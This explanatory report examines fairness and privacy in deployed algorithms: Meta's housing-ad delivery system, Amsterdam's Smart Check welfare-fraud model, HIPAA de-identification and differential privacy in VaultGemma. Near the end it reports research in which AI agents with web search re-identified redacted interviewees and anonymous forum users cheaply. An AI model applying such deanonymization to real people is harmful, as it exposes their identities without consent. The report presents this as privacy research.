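Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 percent are Black, while the country is 60 percent white and 12 percent Black. In an area that is 30 percent white and 60 percent Black, multiplying each group's share of the surname by the ratio of its local to national population share gives 0.6 × 30/60 = 0.3 for white and 0.4 × 60/12 = 2.0 for Black. A resident with that surname therefore has an 87 percent chance (2.0/2.3) of being Black. In an area that is 90 percent white and 3 percent Black, the chance is 10 percent.

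Meta counts a user as a member of a group if the probability exceeds 50 percent. In the example, it would count everyone with that surname in the first area as Black, although 13 percent are white, and everyone in the second as white, although 10 percent are Black. A higher cut-off makes the estimates more accurate but leaves more users unclassified. When Guidehouse tried a 60 percent cut-off on artificial data, the share of ads within a given limit rose or fell by up to about two percentage points, depending on the limit.

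Errors of this kind tend to hide discrimination. If the method misclassifies a random 15 percent of each of two groups as the other, the measured gap is only 70 percent of the true one (1 − 2 × 0.15). A true gap of 14 percent would appear as 9.8 percent and pass. Real errors are not random. The method tends to count Black people in mostly white areas as white, so Meta's figures could also easily fail to show that an ad skipped them.

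To protect privacy, Meta used the estimates only in totals, made none for audiences of fewer than ten people, and added random noise to the totals under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about one person. Guidehouse had Meta process the same artificial ads 30 times to measure the noise's effect. For one ad, the measured gap ranged from 3.1 to 14.1 percent, although the underlying impressions never changed. Across all the ads, however, the noise changed the average share within each limit by less than 0.6 percentage points. The figures were therefore accurate enough to judge Meta's system as a whole, but not to determine whether a particular landlord's ad had reached people equally.

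This is the conflict between privacy and nondiscrimination in practice. Asking every user's race would give better measurements, but it would also create a sensitive record about millions of people, many of whom might refuse to answer, as many job applicants in New York do. (The EU's AI Act makes a narrow exception to the limits on using sensitive data so that some providers can look for bias.)

### What the reviewer could check

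Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse found that Meta had met all eight targets for May to August 2024. It recalculated every figure by putting Meta's own totals into the same formula Meta had used, and its results matched Meta's to the tenth of a percentage point. Because the two calculations shared the same totals and formula, the match is limited evidence that Meta met the targets.

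Guidehouse tested some of the steps behind those totals. It created 10 million artificial users and 10,000 artificial ads, ran them through its own version of the calculations and compared the results with Meta's. The two counts of users in each racial group differed by at most about 0.02 percent. This shows that Meta applied the estimation method correctly, but not how accurate the method is for real people.

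Guidehouse also tested whether flaws in the real data could have changed the verdict. It counted ads as failures if their samples were too small or if large numbers of their impressions were missing from the count by sex or by race. The largest drop was in the share of ads with at least 300 impressions that were within 10 percent by estimated race, which fell from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target of 80.1.

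None of this could show whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly. Guidehouse ran no test ads, and Imana and colleagues report that it had no access to Meta's internal data and received no information on costs. The settlement's terms allowed for more. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the targets, it said that Meta had to provide "any information necessary to verify compliance" and that the court could settle disputes about what that included.

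### Smaller gaps, fewer people reached

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns the VRS on, and once without the label. Running real housing ads without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

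Across 36 pairs of ads, 18 measured by race and 18 by sex, the VRS reduced the gaps. Without it, the gap by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs. With it, the gap was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The gaps by sex were mostly small even without the VRS. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they substituted the average delivery of the ads that ran with the VRS on, which favours the VRS. The result is therefore good evidence that the VRS made delivery similar from one ad to the next, but weaker evidence that delivery matched the eligible audience.

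The gaps shrank, but the ads also reached fewer people. With the VRS on, the number of different people who saw an ad fell by 9.8 percent on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 of them rose by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less. Economists and philosophers call this levelling down, meaning that equality improves because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. These were small, low-budget campaigns for things other than housing, so the loss might be larger or smaller for a large property company.

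The targets do not prevent levelling down, because they measure shares of impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues describe an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women each receive half the impressions, so the gap is zero if the audience is also evenly split.

The targets also count ads rather than viewers, so Meta could meet them by correcting small ads and ignoring large ones. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data. The largest 19 percent, the proportion allowed to exceed the 10 percent limit for race, accounted for 79 percent of all impressions. The researchers found no evidence that Meta had favored small ads in this way, but Guidehouse's method would not have detected it. They recommend setting separate targets for ads of different sizes and measuring the gap by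 the number of people reached.

The researchers tested whether equal delivery requires some loss of reach, as it might if the people an ad is missing cost more to reach. They divided the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in every group than the VRS did for the same money.

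Meta would find this method harder to adopt than the result suggests. The settlement barred it from offering such targeting to housing advertisers, so Meta would have to divide the budget itself. To do that, it would have to assign each user to a racial group before deciding which campaign could reach them, whereas the VRS uses estimated race only in totals. Assigning individual users to groups would require more sensitive data and come closer to disparate treatment.

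### After June 2026

Meta's obligation to the court to meet the targets ended with the settlement's term on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension, a replacement or a final assessment. The department's case summary was last updated in January 2025, and the latest reviewer's report it lists covers May to August 2024, which Guidehouse revised that December. An extension would also have been inconsistent with federal policy, because the department had by then stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability, though fair-housing groups can still sue.

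Some of the older restrictions lasted at least until the final week. In late June 2026, Meta's guide for developers of advertising software, *Ads and Commerce*, still set housing ads to reach all genders and, in general, all adult ages. But these rules limit whom advertisers can target and do nothing about unequal delivery.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS on housing ads, or how strictly. The best evidence of what Meta does without a binding target comes from employment and credit ads, to which it extended the system voluntarily. Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product ad under each label. The audience was 43 to 44 percent Black when the ad was labelled as housing and 55 to 60 percent Black when it was labelled as employment or credit, which is close to the 60 to 65 percent with no label.

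## Welfare fraud detection in Amsterdam and the conflict between fairness measures

Amsterdam, as both provider and deployer, used an algorithm called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city measured how often the algorithm wrongly flagged people from different groups, whereas New York's impact ratio and Meta's delivery gap compare how often each group gets an outcome, whether or not each decision was correct. The city corrected a bias against foreigners, but in a live trial Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. The case also illustrates the mathematical result that several reasonable measures of error usually cannot all be equal across groups at once.

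### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

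The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real problems in more of them. The algorithm scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged those scoring above 0.56. An employee then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

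The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned to predict what investigators had concluded rather than who had broken the rules. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the labelling of these cases was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries.

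### Safeguards and objections

The designers left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. They also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose scores staff could trace to particular characteristics. The city assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, and it consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. All of them approved.

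The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, wanted the whole experiment stopped. It argued in March 2022 that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate. The City of Amsterdam says the council's advice led to the removal of potentially discriminatory variables. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the model for one trait could leave it unfair to people with combinations of traits, such as women with a migration background.

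### Counting wrongful flags

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were justified.

Researchers usually describe a model's mistakes with three numbers:

- The false positive rate is the share of people with nothing wrong in their applications whom the model flags.
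- The false negative rate is the share of people whose applications do deserve investigation whom the model misses.
- Precision is the share of flagged people whose applications do deserve investigation.

Amsterdam chose a fourth measure, the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The city reasoned that equal shares would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, with false negative rates calculated from the other numbers.

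| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Among applicants whose applications had nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to be flagged. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken, so an auditor who looked only at precision, the share of flags that were correct, could have reported a bias against the Dutch.

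The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace a human process. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

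The city tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases involving non-Western applicants counted for less if investigators had found them worth investigating, and for more if investigators had cleared them. The city did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and problem applications, so the model had less to learn from characteristics correlated with nationality.

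In tests, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and they did worse under the reweighted model. The city did not notice this because its bias analysis did not cover parenthood.

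The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a pilot in 2023. The bias reversed:

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model in tests | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

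The journalists also found that Smart Check flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the ones that should be flagged. The city, however, found in its final evaluation that the model performed better and produced fewer false positives than the old method, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no human results from the same months for comparison.

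The pilot was small, so the city's uncertainty about bias is understandable. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a relative difference of 22 percent. That gap is 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. With rates of 20 and 24.4 percent, the same relative difference would be 2.1 standard errors, just enough to count as significant.

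Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, since problem applications were far more common in the training data than in real life. A low threshold would explain the excess flags but not why they fell on different groups. The journalists' figures are also limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city instead ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

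In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost about €535,000. The city returned to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

### Why the measures conflict

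The mathematical result came from the dispute over COMPAS, risk-scoring software used in US courts. ProPublica compared false positive rates, which were nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, while the developer compared precision, which was about the same for both.

Both findings were right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that they are connected through the base rate, *p*, the share of true cases in a group. For COMPAS, a true case is a defendant who reoffends, and for Smart Check it is an application that deserves investigation.

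Take a group of *N* people. It contains *pN* true cases, and the model correctly flags *pN* × (1 − false negative rate) of them. Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one: (1 − precision)/precision. At a precision of 0.8, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate:

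false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, both with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
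| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. The designer could equalize the false positive rates by raising the second group's rate to 20 percent, but the model would then wrongly flag 160 people in that group instead of 40, and its precision there would fall to 50 percent.

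In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Amsterdam's figures imply base rates of about 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent for Dutch ones. If the first model's precision and false negative rate had been the same for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, the formula gives a false positive rate of 43 percent for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26 percent for Dutch ones. The difference in base rates alone would therefore have produced a gap almost as large as the real one.

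Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions:

- A given score stands for the same probability in every group.
- True cases have the same average score in every group.
- People who are not true cases have the same average score in every group.

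All three fairness measures can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The theorem applies whether a model or a person produces the scores, so Amsterdam did not escape the conflict by going back to caseworkers.

### Replies to the theorems

Under the theorems, a standard can still require equality on one measure, and the harm each type of error causes can guide the choice of measure. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a decision tree that separates punitive uses from assistive ones. A needless fraud investigation hurts the person investigated, so false positives matter most. If the city instead searched for people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it, as de Zwart suggested, the worst error would be to miss someone, so false negatives would matter most.

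This reasoning rules out some measures, but for punitive uses the handbook's tree still offers three ways to count false positives: as a share of the whole group, of the people flagged, or of the people who should not have been flagged. The city rejected the second for Smart Check because it thought that option measured efficiency rather than the burden on vulnerable groups.

The model could have met the city's chosen fairness target and still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants with correct applications more often than Dutch ones. If the false positive share had been exactly 15 percent in both groups, with base rates of 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants, the false positive rate would have been 28 percent for Dutch applicants and 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants.

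Another reply is that the base rates may be wrong. Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology develops this point in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. If people whose first language is not Dutch make more innocent mistakes on forms, a careless definition that counts those mistakes as fraud will make fraud look more common among them. A similar measurement problem affected an American algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on other patients who were equally ill.

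Bad labels also distort the error rates. Suppose a model flags 150 of 500 innocent applicants, and biased investigators mistakenly confirm 100 of those flags. An auditor will then count only 50 false positives among the 400 people recorded as innocent, or 12.5 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. A model trained on the investigators' prejudices can therefore look accurate when the same investigators check it.

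If the gap in base rates comes only from bad labels, better labels would remove the conflict. But as Weerts points out, one cannot tell from the data whether a gap reflects real differences or faulty measurement. Fraud data also usually cover only people selected for investigation, so false positive and false negative rates cannot be estimated reliably without further assumptions.

The ideal remedy is to investigate a random sample of applications, which means investigating many people without grounds for suspicion. If 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 fraudulent applications and 970 legitimate ones. The legitimate applications would give a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate, but 30 fraudulent applications split among several groups are far too few to compare false negative rates.

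Finally, a standard could accept approximate equality, which works if the base rates are close. With base rates of 50 and 45 percent, and the precision and false negative rate of the earlier example, the false positive rates are 20 and 16 percent, which a tolerance of five percentage points would allow. Approximate equality works less well when the base rates differ widely. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. To accept Amsterdam's first model, a standard would have to allow a gap of 18 percentage points in the false positive rate.

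### What a standard must state in advance

A provider that chooses the fairness measure after seeing the results can choose one it passes. Suppose a standard applied the four-fifths rule to these measures, requiring the ratio of the lower group's figure to the higher group's to be at least 0.8. Amsterdam's first model would pass on precision, with a ratio of 0.91, but fail on the false positive share (0.77) and the false positive rate (0.59).

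Weerts lists four choices behind any such test: the outcome, the traits, the population and the threshold. Smart Check suggests what a standard would have to specify for each, and adds two more:

- **Outcome:** which error counts, and whether the provider divides it by the whole group, the people flagged or the people with nothing wrong.
- **Traits:** which groups and combinations of groups the test covers. Amsterdam corrected for nationality and missed the effect on parents.
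- **Population and labels:** whose cases the provider tests, who decides which flags were right, and whether the sample includes people whom the model did not flag.
- **Threshold:** the largest acceptable gap, and the number of cases needed to measure it.
- **Baseline:** whether the service must treat groups equally or only more equally than the people it replaces.
- **Testing in use:** when the provider must repeat the test on live cases, and what follows from a bad or unclear result.

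A fairness measure cannot replace a court's judgement, because Dutch law allows a rule with a disparate impact if it pursues a legitimate aim by suitable and necessary means. Weerts stresses that this depends on context. But an agreed test would at least let providers and auditors work from the same figures. When Weerts wrote, more than thirty organisations were drafting a Dutch technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for discrimination.

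Testing before launch will not be enough. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. When Smart Check's pilot ended without a clear answer, its manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. A standard would have to specify in advance whether the provider or the public bears the risk of an inconclusive test.

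## Private records in training data: removing identifiers or limiting what a model can learn

Privacy law stopped Amsterdam from giving journalists individual applicants' records, so the city gave them totals instead. Totals are of little use for training a language model, which learns from the text itself, such as medical notes, emails and conversations. A model can memorise passages of that text, perhaps including details of somebody's illness, and later repeat them to a stranger.

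Two existing standards could limit this danger. HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996, lets hospitals share records freely once they remove the details that identify patients. Differential privacy leaves the records as they are and limits how much any one record can affect the trained model.

### HIPAA: a list or an expert

HIPAA's Privacy Rule binds health-care providers, insurers, billing clearinghouses and their contractors. The rule stops applying to a record once the organisation has de-identified it, so a hospital may sell de-identified notes to an AI developer without asking the patients. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains the two permitted methods.

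Under the first, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The list also covers dates (except the year), exact ages over 89, and places smaller than a state, although the hospital can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last item is "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

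The second method, Expert Determination, requires a person with statistical expertise to find that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert must consider who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain, and must document the analysis.

Safe Harbor is mainly a process standard. A hospital that has removed every identifier on the list passes, whatever risk remains, unless it knows of a way to identify someone. This makes compliance easy to check in a database with a separate column for each identifier. Expert Determination is an outcome standard without a numerical threshold. The risk must be "very small", which could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The expert doesn't need any particular degree or certificate. HHS accepts that data de-identified by either method retain some risk.

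### How researchers re-identify people

Removing names does little to protect people if the remaining details are rare in combination. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and sex together could single out 87 percent of the US population (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). She also identified the Massachusetts governor's medical records in data without names. These findings shaped Safe Harbor, which is why its list of identifiers to remove includes full ZIP codes and birth dates.

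Someone can still use the other details in a record to match it to outside information. Washington State released hospital records that gave the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no patient names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, cites another study in which Sweeney correctly named 25 percent of the participants in a dataset that did comply with Safe Harbor.

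In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help identify patients from de-identified medical notes. They took 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital, and ran software to remove the identifiers listed in HIPAA. They then trained a small language model to guess six facts from each note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the month and year of the note. They searched a database of the hospital's patients for people who matched the guesses and calculated the chance of picking the right patient at random from the matches.

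That chance was at most 0.34 percent, or about 1 in 300, compared with at most 0.0091 percent from guessing the most common value for each fact. HIPAA leaves open whether 1 in 300 is "very small." That rate would correspond to about 170 patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used research collection of hospital records.

The true risk could be lower, because the researchers assumed that the attacker had a complete list of patients and many of the hospital's own notes to learn from, which few outsiders would have. It could also be higher, because their model was a 2018 design and they did not use social media or news reports to narrow down the matches.

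The results for boroughs suggest that better removal software would not solve the problem. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 82.8 with the original notes and 78.4 with the de-identified ones. With only the diagnosis, it still scored 58.6. A hospital can't remove the diagnosis without making the note useless for medical research.

### Why free text and chat logs fit the rule badly

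Removing identifiers from free text requires finding them first. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, compared several programs on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, in which human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. A purpose-built program from Stanford found 75.9 percent of them without the list of patients' details it normally uses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the general-purpose model with the best overall score, found 96.0 percent but missed 211, or about two per note.

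Many of the missed identifiers were local, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. When the researchers described these categories in the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61 it had missed. The AI models also removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these, and all were identifiers. An auditor who used the human annotations as the answer key would have counted these correct removals as errors.

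A tool that finds identifiers well at one hospital may not do so at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found 39 percent of the names in a set of nursing notes, while simple dictionary-based tools found 97 percent in the same notes.

Chat logs raise a further problem because what people talk about can identify them. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Of these, 125 were with scientists, and Anthropic had redacted parts of them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available AI models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues ran an AI agent on 33 interviews, and it named 11 scientists. They judged 9 of the names correct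 but had no answer key to confirm this. A description of a research project is not one of HIPAA's named identifiers, and it would fall under the catch-all only if somebody recognised that it was unique.

The same researchers could check the agent's answers when they tested it on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed names, links and usernames, the agent correctly identified 226 users and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. But if an expert judged a dataset's risk to be very small because a search would take a skilled investigator hours, that expert would now have to reconsider.

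HIPAA's scope is also too narrow for chatbots. Safe Harbor covers identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, but not of a friend whose illness a user describes. The Privacy Rule does not usually bind chatbot companies, because a user who asks about a rash is not dealing with a health-care provider or its contractor.

### The definition of differential privacy

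Differential privacy does not require anyone to decide which details identify a person. It compares what an algorithm would produce with and without a given record. An algorithm *M* satisfies it if, for every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and every set *S* of possible outputs:

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

- *M* is the whole procedure, including its random choices. For an AI model, *M* is the training and its output is the trained model.
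- *D* and *D*′ are the same data with and without the record.
- *S* is any result an outsider might look for, such as "a model that completes this patient's name with the right diagnosis".
- P is the probability of that result, given the algorithm's random choices.
- ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The number e is about 2.718, so the ratio can be at most 2.7 if ε is 1, 7.4 if ε is 2, and almost 3,000 if ε is 8.
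- δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that ratio. It should be well below one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, an algorithm that picked one record at random and published it in full could satisfy the definition.

A survey about an embarrassing subject shows how this works. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero.

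Suppose 10 percent of people would truthfully answer yes. If someone says "yes" in the survey, the chance that their true answer is yes rises only from 10 to 25 percent, so they can plausibly deny it. The researcher can still estimate the true share as 2*q* − 1/2, where *q* is the share of all answers that are "yes". With 300 "yes" answers from 1,000 people, the estimate is 10 percent.

The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows or finds out later, which is its main advantage over HIPAA's list. But it does not prevent all unwelcome inferences. If a model learns from many patients that smokers often get lung disease, an insurer could use that to judge a smoker whose records were never in the data.

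### Clipping and noise

To train a language model with differential privacy, developers change how it learns from each batch of examples. In ordinary training, each example pulls the model's internal numbers in some direction (its gradient), and the software follows the average pull. The private version adds two steps, which Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, write as:

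update = sum of clip(*g*) over the batch + noise, where clip(*g*) = *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*)

Here *g* is one example's pull on the model, ‖*g*‖ is its size and *C* is the largest size allowed. If *C* is 1, clipping shrinks a pull of size 5 to size 1 and leaves a pull of size 0.4 unchanged. The software then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × *C* to every number in the update, to hide the influence each example still has.

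Each update causes some privacy loss, which the developer has to add up over the whole training run to calculate ε. A larger σ gives a smaller ε but a less accurate model. Large batches reduce this loss of accuracy because the gradients of similar examples add up while the amount of noise stays the same.

### What a privacy claim must state

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the US standards institute, is meant to help buyers assess claims about differential privacy. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that the technique makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The guidelines arrange the questions to consider in a pyramid, with the privacy parameter and the unit of protection at the top and the conditions they depend on, such as sound algorithms and secure storage, below.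 They also describe common mistakes that can undermine a guarantee.

A claim that an auditor could check would state four things:

- **ε**, for everything the provider releases. If it trains two models on the same records, each with an ε of 2, the total can reach 4.
- **δ**, together with the number of records, since the size of one means little without the other.
- **The unit of protection**, which is what counts as "one record". If the unit is a message and a user has written 200 messages, an ε of 1 per message can add up to 200 for the user, which is no protection.
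- **The assumptions**, including who can see the raw data, how the software selects examples for each batch, and whether the code does what the proof says.

This is a better template than HIPAA because two providers that state the same unit and assumptions can compare their numbers. But it still sets no threshold that providers must meet, since NIST issued guidelines rather than requirements.

### VaultGemma

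When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest openly available language model trained from the start with differential privacy. It has one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's technical report, points out that training only the last stage privately would have left everything the model had already learned unprotected.

The report states that ε is at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training took 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the largest contribution allowed from one sequence.

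With an ε of 2, someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a sequence was in the training data could become at most about 45 percent sure after examining the model. The δ is less impressive because it is about one divided by the number of sequences, rather than well below that. Google's dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences.

The guarantee treats each sequence separately, even when several contain the same text. A long document can fill several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, ε could reach 14, which allows a ratio of about 1.2 million. Someone whose address is on fifty web pages has no meaningful person-level guarantee. Google also filtered out some personal information before training, but that separate safeguard is not quantified.

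The guarantee also covers only the data Google used to train VaultGemma. If a company trains the model further on its customers' emails without clipping and noise, the guarantee does not cover those emails. Nor does it cover documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question.

Google tested a model trained with differential privacy for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It detected no memorised passages, even when it counted continuations that differed slightly from the original text. Every Gemma model that Google trained without differential privacy, whether earlier or later, had memorised some passages.

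Privacy made the model much less capable, as the scores in Google's report show:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Google compares the result to non-private models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap.

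The largest loss is in factual knowledge, as Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) confirm in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They asked VaultGemma and other models to write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although the articles it had to reproduce did not exist when OpenAI trained it. Gemma 2 2B, which learned from the same data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters, scored 50.3 percent.

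The private models made up replacements for what they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, which makes wrong words more likely. In a separate experiment, they trained an older model on 30 invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data, but with an ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The dataset was tiny, which makes private training unusually hard. These numbers therefore don't carry over to a model like VaultGemma, but they illustrate why rare facts are the most likely to be lost in private training.

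### The cost to small groups

Rare facts often concern small groups of people. In the coin-flip survey, the estimate's standard error is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people but 13 points for a group of 50. An estimate of 10 percent is therefore useful for the larger group but almost worthless for the smaller one.

Training works in a similar way. Suppose 10,000 records each pull one of the model's numbers up by 0.01. Together they pull it up by 100, so noise of about 5 hardly matters. If only 100 records pull in that direction, their total is 1, which is too small to detect under the same noise. Clipping can weaken their effect further, because the model tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar examples, which produce larger pulls that clipping reduces more.

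Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies of this effect. In one, *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained software to recognise a person's sex from a photograph. The software was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and differential privacy widened the gap.

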